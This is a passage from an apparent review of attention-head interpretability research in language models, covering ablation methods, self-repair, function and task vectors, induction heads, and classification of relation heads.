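Huang (2026), in *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?*, shows why comparing heads with random ones is not enough to tie them to one task. Huang tested GPT-2 small on sequences of four words followed by the first three again, and used 100 of them to find the five heads whose individual removal did the most damage. On 100 new sequences, removing one of these heads lowered the log-probability of the right word by 0.41 on average, compared with 0.03 for random heads and 0.05 for heads from the same layers. But removing them did not hurt copying significantly more than arithmetic (p = 0.078), and a larger repeat gave weaker evidence of a difference (p = 0.274).

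The superclass result in GPT-2 xl has the same weakness. Removing random heads has almost no effect, but removing the superclass heads lowers the score by 30 points on the control task and 39 on the target task. Those heads matter for both tasks, and only a small part of their importance seems specific to superclasses.

Elhelo and Geva drew random heads from the whole model, although relation heads lie mostly in the middle and upper layers. *Emergent Symbolic Mechanisms Support Abstract Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2025) instead replaced each removed head with the lowest-scoring head in the same layer. This matches the depth but picks the head least likely to matter, so a random choice within each layer, as in Huang's test, is fairer. Huang also chose heads on one set of examples and tested them on another, whereas Elhelo and Geva used the same word pairs to rank heads and test the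 model. The overlap is less serious because they ranked heads by weights rather than by performance on the prompts, but testing on new countries would be stronger.

Huang also found that a common implementation of head ablation fails to isolate the intended head, because it zeroes part of a layer's output after the output matrix has mixed the heads together. The measured effects had almost no correlation (0.06) with those of a correct ablation. Elhelo and Geva's experiment is unlikely to contain this mistake, since it would probably not have destroyed accuracy on capitals while leaving the control tasks intact.

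### What zeroing removes

Zero is not a neutral output for a head. Suppose a capital head's output is split into two parts:

output for France = average output over all countries + part specific to France

Zeroing a head removes both its average output and the part that varies with the prompt. Mean ablation, which Lv and colleagues used on their prompts about capitals, replaces the output with its average and so removes only the part that varies. Resample ablation replaces it with the head's output on another prompt. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024) describes mean and resample ablation as more principled than zeroing because they keep the model closer to its normal range.

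Chughtai and colleagues found that a model's predictions of capitals depend heavily on contributions common to all countries. Zeroing a head that promotes cities in general could therefore lower accuracy even if the head never linked France to Paris. Replacing each head's output with its average over all the countries on the list would distinguish such a head from one that links each country to its capital, but Elhelo and Geva report only results from zeroing.

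Zeroing can also disturb components unrelated to the task, because later layers receive a vector unlike any they received in training and may work worse as a result. *Extracting Interpretable Task-Specific Circuits from Large Language Models for Faster Inference* (2024) compared the two methods as ways to cut a model down to the parts needed for one task. With zeroing, more components had to be kept to preserve performance. Random removal had little effect in most of Elhelo and Geva's tests, which suggests that this kind of damage is limited, though relation heads may write larger outputs than the average head.

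Mean ablation has its own problem, because its result depends on which prompts are averaged. *Thinking Sparks!* (2025) used zeroing for open-ended mathematics, where prompts differed so much that mean ablation barely distinguished one group of heads from another. Elhelo and Geva's prompts avoid this problem because those for a given relation are identical except for one word.

### When other components compensate

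Ablation can also make a head look less important than it is. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) studied a 7-billion-parameter DeepMind model on 1,209 factual prompts, such as one about the sport Honus Wagner played. They replaced the output of one attention layer at a time with its output on other prompts. Often a later attention layer then contributed more to the answer, and late MLPs, which normally lower the score of the leading answer, lowered it less. For ablations in the middle layers, these two changes restored about 70 per cent of the lost score.

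Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, found the same effect for individual heads on ordinary text. They define self-repair as

self-repair = change in the answer's score − change in the head's own contribution

If a head adds 0.5 to the answer's score and removing it lowers the score by only 0.2, the self-repair is 0.5 − 0.2 = 0.3. Self-repair varied widely from word to word and sometimes exceeded the head's own contribution.

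Part of the effect arises because the model divides the residual stream by a measure of its length before computing the final scores. Removing a head usually makes this vector shorter, so the model divides by a smaller number and every remaining contribution grows. Rushing and Nanda roughly estimate that this alone makes up for around 30 per cent of a head's contribution. Zeroing affects the length most. For one head in a small Pythia model, on the words where it contributed most, zeroing increased the scaling every time, while resample ablation did so 91 per cent of the time.

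Removing one head at a time also fails to reveal the backup name movers in GPT-2 small. In *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026), this method ranked the eight known backups near the bottom. A backup had a 60 per cent chance of ranking above another head, compared with 50 per cent for random guessing. Once the three main name movers had been removed, that chance rose to 94 per cent.

This supports removing large sets of heads, as Elhelo and Geva did, because these sets may contain the backups as well as the main heads. Other parts of the model could still compensate. *When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (2026) zeroed ten retrieval heads (heads that fetch information from earlier in the text) in GPT-2 xl. The rest of the model restored 0.97 units of the answer's score relative to its competitors. About half of this (0.51) came from heads and MLPs that do not suppress copying.

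Researchers disagree about whether components take over a missing function. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that the compensating components were already counteracting the signal before ablation, and that removing it only leaves them nothing to counteract. They weakened the signal in steps while four models judged statements true or false. For 68 of 81 downstream components, the response changed roughly in proportion to the signal, rather than starting suddenly as it would if backups switched on only after a failure. The experiment covers one task and mostly tracks units smaller than heads, so it doesn't settle how backup name movers work.

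On either account, compensation makes losses smaller. It could explain why Llama-3.1 70B keeps 90 per cent accuracy on languages after losing 133 heads, but it can't explain the collapse on capitals.

### When accuracy does not fall

Elhelo and Geva removed 35 pronoun heads from Llama-3.1 8B and 154 from the 70B model at the last position, without lowering accuracy. The models therefore don't need these heads there to choose the right pronoun on this prompt. The heads may still contribute when present. Accuracy records only whether the right word ranks first, so a model could give "she" a much lower probability and still score 98 per cent. Huang recommends measuring the probability of the right word, which would reveal such a change. The heads could also contribute at an earlier position, where Elhelo and Geva left them on.

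Other models also contain heads that look useful but are dispensable. Maka and colleagues found translation heads that attend to gender clues but are not crucial to the model's choice of word. *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (2026) describes an earlier study in which removing 18 of a translation model's 48 heads had little effect. Some of the dispensable heads had patterns that people could easily interpret, while some of the critical ones did not.

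Removing 54 heads from Llama-3.1 8B, including the three that pass the threshold for Spanish, left its Spanish translations of common words intact. The model can evidently translate these words without those heads' direct English-to-Spanish mappings. Elhelo and Geva did not test what it used instead, so the result is consistent with translation through concept heads but does not favor that explanation over others.

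## Function vectors: heads that signal which relation to apply

Given the prompt "hot: cold, fast: slow, good:", a model has to identify that the examples pair opposites before a head that maps words to their antonyms can help. Todd and colleagues found a few heads, mostly in the middle layers, that pass this information to the end of the prompt. The sum of these heads' average outputs is the task's function vector, which can make a model produce opposites even when the prompt contains no examples.

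### From example prompts to one vector

Todd and colleagues began with a simpler test on GPT-J. They averaged the residual-stream vector at the last token over many antonym prompts, then added this average to the stream while the model processed a new word without examples. At layer 12, this made the model give the right opposite 24.3 per cent of the time. The average therefore contained information about the task, but also everything else the model had computed by that layer. To isolate the task information, they examined individual heads, since only attention can bring information from the examples to the last position.

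The procedure has four steps, shown here for antonyms.

1. Average each head's output. Each prompt contains ten pairs of opposites and then a new word. Todd and colleagues used 100 prompts that GPT-J completed correctly, and averaged the output a_h of each head h at the last token:

   ā_h(t) = (1 / |P_t|) Σ a_h(p)

   where t is the task and the sum runs over the prompts p in the set P_t. The new word differs from prompt to prompt, so most of what a head writes about any particular word averages out.

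2. Patch the average into misleading prompts. In 25 further prompts, they shuffled the answers, so that "hot" might be paired with "slow". They replaced one head's output with its average from step 1 and measured the change in the probability P of the right opposite y:

   effect(h, p̃) = P(y | p̃, with ā_h(t) as the output of h) − P(y | p̃)

   where p̃ is a shuffled prompt.

3. Rank the heads. They averaged the effect of each head over the shuffled prompts and over 18 tasks.

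4. Add up the averages of the top heads. For GPT-J, they used the top ten of its 448 heads, a set A:

   v_t = Σ ā_h(t), summed over the heads h in A

The heads in A are the same for every task, but their outputs are averaged over antonym prompts to make the antonym vector and over capital prompts to make the capital vector. In GPT-J, ten heads were enough for most tasks, and adding more brought little improvement. For Llama 2 70B, A contains 100 of the model's 5,120 heads. No head has a large effect alone. The strongest one in GPT-J raises the probability of the right answer by about 5 percentage points on average.

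To test the vector, they added it to the residual stream at the last token of a new prompt, about a third of the way through the model (layer 9 in GPT-J). They did not change the model's weights.

### Performing a task without examples

The table gives average accuracy, in per cent, over six tasks: antonyms, capitalisation, capitals, English to French, past tense and plurals.

| Model | Shuffled examples | Shuffled examples plus vector | No examples | No examples plus vector |
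|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J | 39.1 | 90.8 | 5.5 | 57.5 |
| GPT-NeoX | 32.5 | 90.7 | 6.7 | 57.1 |
| Llama 2 70B | 52.3 | 96.5 | 8.2 | 83.8 |

These figures cover only the words that a model gets right when given ten correct examples, so the 57.5 per cent for GPT-J means that the vector recovers a little over half of the answers that the model gets right with the examples. Todd and colleagues found similar effects when they included the other words.

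Prompts without examples are a harder test than prompts with shuffled examples, because shuffled examples still show the model what kind of answer to give. If ten countries are paired with the wrong capitals, for instance, every answer is still a capital. Adding the average of the whole residual stream worked almost as well as the function vector on shuffled prompts (79.5 per cent), but raised accuracy without examples to only 9.5 per cent.

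On 34 further tasks, GPT-J averaged 46.1 per cent accuracy without examples and Llama 2 70B averaged 74.2 per cent. In GPT-J, the vectors had little effect on some of these tasks, including giving synonyms and naming the sport an athlete plays.

Todd and colleagues also added the vectors in ordinary sentences rather than lists of examples. For these tests, they added the vector at the end of the prompt and at every token the model generated. Given prompts such as "When I think of the word 'maximum', it usually means", GPT-J produced the word's opposite within five tokens in 0.3 per cent of cases without the antonym vector and 67.7 per cent with it. Across five sentence templates, the rate with the vector ranged from 46.0 to 67.7 per cent.

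GPT-J normally continued "When you think of Netherlands," with tulips, windmills and cheese, but with the capital vector it continued with Amsterdam. The same vector led to Rome after a sentence about Italy and to Ulaanbaatar after one about Mongolia. Because the vector is identical for every country, it cannot determine which city the model names, so the rest of the model must look up the answer.

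The French vector sometimes led GPT-J to keep writing in French after translating a word, such as "knight" to "chevalier". The examples had shown only single words, so the vector seems to signal French in general as well as the translation of the given word.

### What the vector contains

Projecting a function vector onto the vocabulary often gives words of the right type. The top tokens for capitals are "Moscow", "Bangkok", "Paris", "London" and "Madrid", and those for past tense include "received" and "changed". The antonym vector gives "lesser", "counterpart", "wrong", "negate" and "destroy", which suggest reversal but are not opposites of any one word. The translation vectors mostly give meaningless fragments.

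A vector could work just by making all capitals more likely, with the country in the prompt determining which one ranks first. To test this, Todd and colleagues constructed new vectors whose vocabulary projections matched the original's, either on only the 100 most probable tokens or on all 50,000 or so. The table gives GPT-J's percentage accuracy on prompts without examples.

| Task | Function vector | Match on top 100 tokens | Match on all tokens |
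|---|---|---|---|
| Antonym | 48.2 | 4.8 | 39.6 |
| Capitalisation | 70.5 | 5.7 | 51.5 |
| Capital | 83.2 | 58.1 | 29.0 |
| English to French | 44.7 | 4.8 | 42.0 |
| Past tense | 19.7 | 4.4 | 6.8 |
| Plural | 47.0 | 23.3 | 27.4 |

A vector that promotes the same 100 words as the antonym function vector almost completely fails to produce opposites. Capitals are the exception, since promoting the top 100 tokens alone recovers most of the effect, although this result varied a lot between runs. The capital vector may work largely by promoting city names.

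The good results for antonyms and French in the last column are weak evidence that vocabulary is what matters. They come from matching the probabilities of all 50,000 tokens, which are far more numbers than the 4,096 in the original vector, so matching them all may come close to rebuilding that vector.

Antonyms also show that the vector can't work just by adding a fixed shift to the word's representation. As with Feucht and colleagues' analogies, the same shift can't turn both "big" into "small" and "small" into "big", but one antonym vector works in both directions. Todd and colleagues found the same with sequences that return to their start, where one vector made GPT-J answer "Monday" for "Sunday", "January" for "December" and "a" for "z". The vector must therefore change what later layers do with the word.

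Function vectors work best in the early and middle layers, and their effect drops close to zero in roughly the last third of the model. This is evidence that they do more than raise the scores of certain words, because a vector that only did that should still work in the late layers. Merullo and colleagues' vectors for capitals and past tense, which came from MLPs, show the opposite pattern and work in the last layers.

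### Adding and subtracting tasks

Todd and colleagues tested whether function vectors can be combined, using lists such as "Italy, Russia, China, Japan, France". One task is to copy the first item, another is to copy the last, and a third is to give the capital of the first. They combined the vectors for these tasks to get one for a fourth task, giving the capital of the last item:

v(last capital) = v(last copy) + v(first capital) − v(first copy)

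If the vectors combine as the formula assumes, this should produce "Paris". The table compares the combined vector with a function vector taken directly from examples of the fourth task, and with ten examples in the prompt. Accuracy is in per cent and covers all the lists, including those the model gets wrong with examples.

| Model | Ten examples | Direct function vector | Combined vector |
|---|---|---|---|
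| GPT-J | 32 | 15 | 60 |
| Llama 2 13B | 86 | 73 | 37 |
| Llama 2 70B | 81 | 91 | 94 |

In GPT-J, the combined vector does better than the examples, but in Llama 2 13B it does much worse. The results also depend on the task. For translating the last item into French, the combined vector reached only 6 per cent in GPT-J and 17 per cent in Llama 2 70B, compared with 45 and 84 per cent for ten examples. Todd and colleagues suggest that the successes reflect two separable parts of the task, selecting a word and transforming it, though that could be true for capitals but not in general.

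### Task vectors from a whole layer

Hendel and colleagues' task vectors, from the same year, also represent the task that examples demonstrate. Hendel and colleagues take the entire residual-stream vector at one layer, at the last token of a prompt with examples, and substitute it for the vector at the last token of a prompt without examples. They end the example prompt with a dummy word instead of the word they want the model to process, so that the vector doesn't contain the answer.

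A task vector therefore combines the outputs of all earlier heads and MLPs, and finding one means searching over layers but not heads. It can show that a model represents the task at some layer, but not which heads put the information there. A function vector is added to the residual stream, whereas a task vector replaces the stream's contents. Todd and colleagues added their layer average to the stream instead of replacing the stream with it, so its low score of 9.5 per cent doesn't count against task vectors.

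### How these heads differ from relation heads

A relation head for capitals supplies the answer, while a function-vector head only signals that the answer should be a capital. In prompts with examples, the top function-vector heads found by Todd and colleagues attend mostly to the example answers, such as "cold" and "slow" in the antonym prompt. A relation head instead has to attend to the new word, "good", to write its opposite.

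The two kinds of head may be less separate than they look, because researchers find them with different methods. MAPS scores a head's weights without considering attention, while Todd and colleagues' patching measures what the head does on one kind of prompt. A single head could pass both tests. For example, a capital head could count as a function-vector head because its average output would favour capitals in general. Neither Todd and colleagues nor Yin and Steinhardt (2025), in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, tested whether their heads' value-output matrices implement relations. Yin and Steinhardt's models include GPT-2 xl and Pythia 6.9B, which Elhelo and Geva also used, so a direct comparison would be possible.

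GPT-2 small gives an unusually clear case of a function vector that signals the relation without supplying the answer. *Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation* reports adding a form of function vector for capitals to this model on 120 prompts without examples. The model named a capital city every time, but almost never the capital of the country in the prompt. The vector only slightly favoured capitals from the examples used to build it. When it was projected onto the vocabulary, those capitals had a median rank of 9, and capitals that appeared in neither the examples nor the test had a median rank of 34, compared with about 21,000 for unrelated words.

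GPT-2 small has a head that maps countries to capitals, L9H8, but the signal was not enough to rank the right capital first. In larger models it often is enough. A function vector could do this by changing the queries of later relation heads so that they attend to the country. This is a guess, because Todd and colleagues did not trace which later components respond to the vector.

### Whether different relations use different heads

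Todd and colleagues ranked heads by their effects averaged over many tasks, which favours heads that matter for many relations. A head that signalled only antonyms would have its effect diluted by the 17 other tasks. The same ten heads work for both antonyms and capitals, but this doesn't rule out that some relations have signalling heads of their own.

Rankings for single tasks are better evidence of whether relations share heads. When Todd and colleagues broke down the results for GPT-J by task, they found much the same heads near the top each time. The mean-field study used the original patching method to rank heads in Gemma-2-2B separately for six tasks, and head 14.0 came first for all six. Relations therefore seem to share many of their signalling heads, which write different vectors for different relations.

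The mean-field study also tested a way to choose heads without patching. It compares a head's average output on a task's example prompts with what the head would be expected to write from its average behaviour on ordinary text. For head h, the difference is

r_h = average output at the final colon of the task's prompts − expected output at a colon

The method ranks heads by the length of r_h. It needs only one run of the model per prompt and no shuffled examples, whereas patching needs a separate run for every head and prompt.

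In GPT-J, the mean-field method chose four to seven of the ten heads that patching chose, and the vectors from the two selections worked equally well. In Gemma-2-2B, the selections shared only two or three of ten heads. Patching chose heads in layers 12 to 15, while the mean-field method chose heads in layers 6 to 9 that varied more between tasks. The table shows the share of 120 test words that Gemma-2-2B got right without examples. For each selection, the study tested both the sum of the heads' average outputs, as in Todd and colleagues' method, and the sum of the differences r_h.

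| Task | Patching heads, average outputs | Patching heads, differences | Mean-field heads, average outputs | Mean-field heads, differences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Antonym | 0.57 | 0.82 | 0.79 | 0.76 |
| Capital | 0.91 | 0.91 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Past tense | 0.47 | 0.87 | 0.96 | 0.93 |
| Language | 0.27 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.37 |
| Currency | 0.07 | 0.38 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| English to French | 0.00 | 0.10 | 0.38 | 0.26 |

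The study calls the two selections comparable, which is true on average, but they differ greatly on individual relations. The mean-field heads are better for past tense and translation, and useless for capitals and currencies. With the heads chosen by patching, using the differences instead of the average outputs usually improved the result and never made it worse, probably because the subtraction removes what those heads write at any colon.

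For antonyms and past tense, two largely separate groups of heads can each provide a working signal, so a list of ten function-vector heads does not fully show where a model represents the relation. The earlier group may write information that the later group reads, or the two may work in parallel.

*Causality ≠ Invariance* (2026) also shows that the choice of criterion strongly affects which heads are selected. It compares function-vector heads, chosen for their causal effect, with heads chosen because their outputs represent a concept consistently across prompt formats, such as open-ended and multiple-choice questions. The two groups lie in similar layers, but their top 20 heads barely overlap. Even with patching from one format to the other, the function-vector heads had a larger effect on the answer than the more consistent heads.

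### Function-vector heads and induction heads

Function-vector heads attend to the answers in the examples, and induction heads attend to the token that followed an earlier occurrence of the current token. In a list of examples, both can attend to the same words, so Todd and colleagues tested their ten GPT-J heads on repeated random tokens. Three of them (8.1, 12.10 and 24.6) put 31 to 56 per cent of their attention on the token an induction head should attend to, but others did not behave like induction heads.

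Yin and Steinhardt compared function-vector heads with induction heads in 12 models with 70 million to 7 billion parameters, taking the top 2 per cent of heads on each score. In seven models, no head was in both groups, and in the other five, the overlap was 5 to 15 per cent. The two scores are still related. In most models, the function-vector heads rank around the 90th to 95th percentile for induction, and the induction heads rank about as high on the function-vector score. The function-vector heads tend to be slightly deeper in the model than the induction heads.

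This correlation complicates ablation, because removing the best induction heads also removes some heads that carry function vectors. Yin and Steinhardt first removed the top heads of each kind by replacing each head's output with its average, and both removals lowered accuracy on tasks with ten examples. They then repeated the test but left in place any head in the top 2 per cent for the other kind. In models with more than a billion parameters, removing induction heads now lowered accuracy about as little as removing random heads, but removing function-vector heads still lowered it substantially. They selected the heads using 26 tasks and measured accuracy on 19 others.

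The result seems to contradict Olsson and colleagues, who argued that induction heads account for most in-context learning. Much of the disagreement comes from how the two studies measure in-context learning. Olsson and colleagues compared prediction error early and late in a text. When Yin and Steinhardt used this measure, induction heads mattered more than function-vector heads in models above 345 million parameters, though the gap shrank as models grew. Induction heads can therefore matter for predicting long texts without being the main reason a model continues "hot: cold, fast: slow, good:" with "bad".

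In the Pythia models, induction heads appear at around step 1,000 of 143,000 training steps, and function-vector heads at around step 16,000. Many function-vector heads start out behaving like induction heads, and their induction scores fall as their function-vector scores rise. Yin and Steinhardt found no heads that changed in the other direction.

One proposed explanation is that induction is a simpler mechanism that helps a model learn the more effective function-vector mechanism. Another possibility is that these heads keep doing both, and their induction scores fall because their attention becomes more varied. Removing function-vector heads with low induction scores still hurts performance a lot, which is evidence against this second explanation. But the first explanation is also incomplete. Some function-vector heads never behaved like induction heads, and no one has tested whether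 function-vector heads still form when induction heads are missing. Accuracy on tasks with examples in the prompt also starts to rise when induction heads appear, long before function-vector heads do.

*Emergent Symbolic Mechanisms Support Abstract Reasoning in Large Language Models* links the two differently. It identifies "symbolic induction heads", which continue a pattern of abstract roles instead of a sequence of particular tokens. These heads also lie in the middle layers and attend mainly to the last item of each example. The study concludes that their outputs can be regarded as function vectors, which would make some function-vector heads a more abstract form of induction head.

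### When the signal forms, and where it fails

Li, Campbell and colleagues (2025), in *Just-in-time and distributed task representations in language models*, examined how the signal develops over a prompt in Google's Gemma 3 and Alibaba's Qwen3 models. They mainly used task vectors, taken from different points in prompts that mark each word with "Q:" and each answer with "A:". Vectors from the colon just before an answer made the models perform the task without examples, while those from most other punctuation and labels had almost no effect.

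A simple classifier trained on vectors from the other positions could tell 14 tasks apart almost perfectly, and accuracy stayed high for nine tasks that used the same vocabulary. A vector can therefore encode which task the model is doing without being able to make the model do that task elsewhere.

More examples generally made the vector more effective. But Li and colleagues found two counting tasks, such as counting how many of three words are colours, for which more examples helped the model without helping the vector much. These tasks may need several intermediate steps that one vector cannot restore. *How Few-Shot Examples Add Up* (2026) extracts a function vector from each prompt separately, instead of averaging over many prompts, to trace what single examples contribute.

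The vectors also failed on sequences of different tasks. When each example asked for an antonym, then a capital, then a French translation, the vector from the colon restored only the antonym. The model seems to form the signal for the next task at the comma before it. Vectors taken from those commas gave 20 to 46 per cent accuracy on the following answer, while the vector from the colon, inserted at the same place, gave less than 1 per cent.

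Li and colleagues repeated their main tests with function vectors, choosing heads separately for each task. The results on Qwen3 were similar, but on Gemma 3 they could not get function vectors to work at all in prompts without examples. Task vectors did work on Gemma 3, so the models must represent these tasks. The residual stream in Gemma 3 grows over the layers, and Li and colleagues suspect that an added vector is too small to matter unless the researcher scales it up. Task vectors avoid this problem because they replace the stream instead of adding to it. In the mean-field study, the researchers chose a scale by trial and error before adding their vectors to Gemma-2-2B, but no one has shown that this solves the problem in Gemma 3.

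Yanaka and Yamamoto (2026), in *Revisiting the Systematicity in Negation in the Era of In-Context Learning*, tested a harder kind of relation, in which the input is a sentence. One task was to find the negating word, such as "not" in "I do not call customer service often", and another was to find the part of the sentence it negates. On sentences that the models got right with ten examples, function vectors reached about 90 per cent accuracy for the negating word in GPT-J and 80 per cent in Qwen3-4B. For the negated part, accuracy was between 0 and 50 per cent, depending on the model and the required answer format.

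The success with negating words is less impressive than it looks, because always answering "not" would be right for 64.7 per cent of the sentences, slightly more than either model achieved with ten examples (62.0 and 64.3 per cent). A vector that only promoted "not" could therefore score well. Task vectors were better than function vectors at finding the negated part, perhaps because replacing the stream can remove an earlier wrong answer that an added vector would leave in place.

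## Heads with several relations, and heads that fit no category

Many of the heads that pass the test for capitals also pass it for other relations, so a label such as "capital head" can leave out part of what a head does. In all six models, most heads don't pass the test for any relation.

### Several categories in one head

Elhelo and Geva report the share of each model's classified heads that belong to more than one of the four categories. The table shows this share and the number of passes per 100 heads, calculated from their counts for each relation. A head counts once for each relation it implements or suppresses.

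| Model | Passes per 100 heads | Classified heads in more than one category |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 xl | 45.6 | 38% |
| Phi-2 | 36.8 | 29% |
| Pythia 6.9B | 26.4 | 20% |
| Pythia 12B | 22.5 | 20% |
| Llama-3.1 8B | 11.8 | 11% |
| Llama-3.1 70B | 6.4 | 11% |

Elhelo and Geva conclude that the share generally falls as models get larger, and suggest that the design of Llama-3.1's attention may make the 8B model an exception. However, the two Pythia models have the same share, and so do the two Llama models, so size makes no visible difference within either family. The share follows the number of passes more closely. The more relations a model's heads pass for, the more often two relations will fall on the same head.

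Overlap is still more common than expected by chance. If the passes were distributed among heads at random, about 15 per cent of the classified heads in GPT-2 xl and 2 per cent in Llama-3.1 70B would span more than one category. Relations therefore cluster in certain heads even in the largest model, and that model's low share of multi-category heads is weak evidence that its heads are more specialised.

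A head may span categories because it does different things with different words. For example, the successor head in Pythia-1.4B also completes acronyms. Or a head may apply one broad operation that falls under several categories. A head that promoted everything associated with a word could produce "animal" for "tiger" (knowledge), "hate" for "love" (linguistic) and "gato" for "cat" (translation). Relation scores can't be used to distinguish these cases, because each score covers only one list.

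Depending on the model, 20 to 36 per cent of classified heads suppress the target words of at least one relation. The assignment rule treats promotion and suppression alike, so a "knowledge" head may lower the score of "Santiago" when it attends to "Chile". Suppression is more common for some relations than others. In GPT-2 xl, 71 heads copy names and 23 suppress them, while 47 heads promote the following year and five suppress it. In Llama-3.1 8B, the best suppression head for comparatives covers 81 per cent of the list, and the best promoting head covers 60 per cent. Copy suppression counteracts earlier predictions of a repeated word, but Elhelo and Geva don't examine whether anything similar explains the suppression of comparatives.

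In *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models*, Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2024) had already studied a running model and found heads with several uses. They examined how GPT-2 medium completes sentences like the one about Mary and John, and how it names the colour of an object mentioned earlier. According to Elhelo and Geva, the heads that copy names in the first task overlap considerably with those that copy colours in the second.

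MAPS classifies all of these heads as name copiers, including those found through the colour task. It also classifies many of them as heads for general copying, capitals, languages or the following year. A name such as "name mover" therefore reflects the task in which researchers happened to find the head, and they could have named it differently if they had used another task.

### Layers, groups and different models

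In every model, relation heads lie mostly in the middle and upper layers. This may partly reflect where vocabulary projection works, because early heads could also implement relations but write them in a form that only later layers convert into word scores.

In Llama-3.1, neighbouring heads often implement the same relation, or one promotes the relation's targets and another suppresses them. These models use grouped-query attention, in which several heads in a layer share one key matrix and one value matrix. A group has four heads in the 8B model and eight in the 70B model. Each head keeps its own output matrix, so the heads in a group extract the same information from a token such as "Chile" but could map it to different outputs.

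Sharing makes similar relations likely but not inevitable. It also means that the number of relation heads in Llama-3.1 is not the number of independent mechanisms. For example, the 26 capital heads in the 70B model could fit into as few as four groups, but Elhelo and Geva do not report how many groups the heads occupy.

They also compare models from different families, and find that the best head for a given relation often has a similar score in each. They take this as support for the universality hypothesis, which holds that different networks learn similar features and mechanisms. The best scores for five relations show how far the similarity goes:

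| Relation | GPT-2 xl | Pythia 6.9B | Llama-3.1 70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Country to capital | 0.98 | 0.97 | 0.87 |
| Work to location | 0.31 | 0.29 | 0.31 |
| Word to synonym | 0.21 | 0.36 | 0.27 |
| Verb to past tense | 0.28 | 0.81 | 0.81 |
| Word to first letter | 0.32 | 0.67 | 0.95 |

The first three rows fit the hypothesis and the last two do not. Llama-3.1 8B, which Elhelo and Geva leave out of their comparison, fits even less well, since its best capital head scores 0.49. Even equal scores are limited evidence, because they may reflect how hard the word list is. The workplace list, for example, counts only one of several reasonable answers as correct. Two heads can also reach the same score with different matrices, one by storing pairs and the other by implementing a rule.

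Within a model, many heads implement the same relation to different degrees. Elhelo and Geva point out that this matters for attempts to locate or edit knowledge in a model, because changing the strongest heads leaves many weaker ones unchanged.

### Searching without a list

Testing heads against a list of 20 relations can only identify functions on that list. So Elhelo and Geva also used MAPS in the opposite direction, starting from a head and looking for what its strongest mappings have in common.

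The obvious starting point is the highest scores in the head's table M, but these favour tokens with long embedding vectors, and many of them can come from a single row. Elhelo and Geva instead look for the tokens that the value-output matrix stretches most:

σ_t = ‖e_t W_VO‖ / ‖e_t‖

Here e_t is the embedding of token t, and the double bars stand for the length of a vector. Dividing by the original length removes the advantage of long embeddings. For heads in GPT-2 xl, the mappings found this way barely overlap with the highest-scoring entries in M, with an average overlap of 0.01 on a scale where 1 means identical sets.

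For each of the 2,224 heads in GPT-2 xl and Pythia 6.9B, they listed the 30 tokens with the highest σ and each token's top five targets. They then asked GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, to describe the clearest pattern in the list or answer "Unclear".

GPT-4o described a pattern for 62 per cent of the heads. The rate was 60 to 96 per cent in the middle and upper layers, and 20 to 60 per cent in the early and last layers. Elhelo and Geva inspected 107 heads with a pattern and classed 38 per cent as semantic, 36 per cent as algorithmic and 26 per cent as linguistic.

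Head 16.11 in Pythia 6.9B maps a period of time to a longer one: "week" to "months", "month" to "year" and "years" to "decades". This is an ordinary relation that would have been easy to test if someone had thought of it.

Other heads associate words by topic. Head 26.2 in GPT-2 xl maps "Jedi" to "lightsaber" and "Kenobi", "Klingon" to "starship", and "Skyrim" to "Magicka". These words all come from science fiction and fantasy, but no single relation connects each source to its targets, so a list of pairs would describe the head poorly.

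To check GPT-4o's answers, five graduate students examined 272 heads from the two models. They counted something as a pattern only if it held for at least 20 of the 30 tokens. In 80 per cent of cases, GPT-4o was right about whether a pattern existed. In 87 per cent of its errors, it described a pattern that the students could not see. It described a pattern for 95 per cent of the heads where the students saw one, and they rated fewer than 2 per cent of its descriptions "poor".

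The 62 per cent figure is probably too high, because GPT-4o invented patterns for about 17 per cent of the heads checked (87 per cent of the 20 per cent it got wrong). If the sample is typical, more than a quarter of GPT-4o's descriptions refer to patterns that people do not find, and just under half of all heads have a recognisable pattern. The students also saw GPT-4o's description while they judged, which may have helped them see patterns they would otherwise have missed.

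Some patterns may also have been missed. Elhelo and Geva counted any GPT-4o response containing the string "clear" as finding no pattern, because the model sometimes explained at length that a pattern was unclear. A response that called a pattern clear would also have been counted as finding none.

The search also covers little of what each head does. It uses only 30 of about 50,000 tokens and checks which targets a head promotes, not which it suppresses. It could miss that a head maps every country to its capital if the head stretches the vectors of other words more than those of country names.

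Elhelo and Geva also measured how narrow each head's operation is, without identifying the operation. They calculated how unevenly σ is distributed over the vocabulary and how many different tokens are the top target of at least one source token. Heads in early layers tend to affect a small set of tokens especially strongly. Later heads act on more inputs but map them to a smaller set of outputs.

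### Heads that serve a topic

In *Head Pursuit*, Basile, Maiorca and colleagues (2025) looked for topic heads in Mistral-7B using the heads' outputs instead of their weights. They ran the model on general-knowledge questions, averaged each head's output over the words of each question, and searched for the few unembedding vectors that together best reproduce these averages. For head 24.20, the top tokens were "British", "American", "European", "German" and "English". For head 25.14, they were all names of months.

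To find the heads for a chosen topic, Basile and colleagues ranked heads by how much of the variation in their outputs could be explained using only words from that topic. Reversing the sign of the outputs of the top eight heads for country names, 0.8 per cent of the total, clearly reduced performance on questions whose answer is a country. Performance on other questions fell more slowly. Reversing random heads from the same layers had no significant effect, and reversing heads chosen with the logit lens harmed performance on both kinds of question equally.

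This supports the idea that a small group of heads matters especially for one topic, but it doesn't identify a relation. A head that writes "German" might map Germany to its language, or it might promote nationalities whenever a question is about a person. The reversal can't distinguish between these possibilities because it disrupts both.

### The case against naming heads

Cho, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Contextualization by Reinterpreting Attention Head Channels*, object to naming heads. Researchers typically choose a task, find the heads that matter for it and name them after what they see. They argue that this produces a growing list of head types without showing how the types relate to each other, and that giving each head one name hides its other functions.

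They propose to describe a head by the singular vectors of its matrices. A matrix treats some directions differently from others. It may respond strongly to vectors that point one way and almost ignore those that point another. Singular value decomposition splits its work into separate steps, each with a direction it reads, a direction it writes and a strength. For the value-output matrix, this gives

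e W_VO = Σ ω_i (e · v_i) o_i

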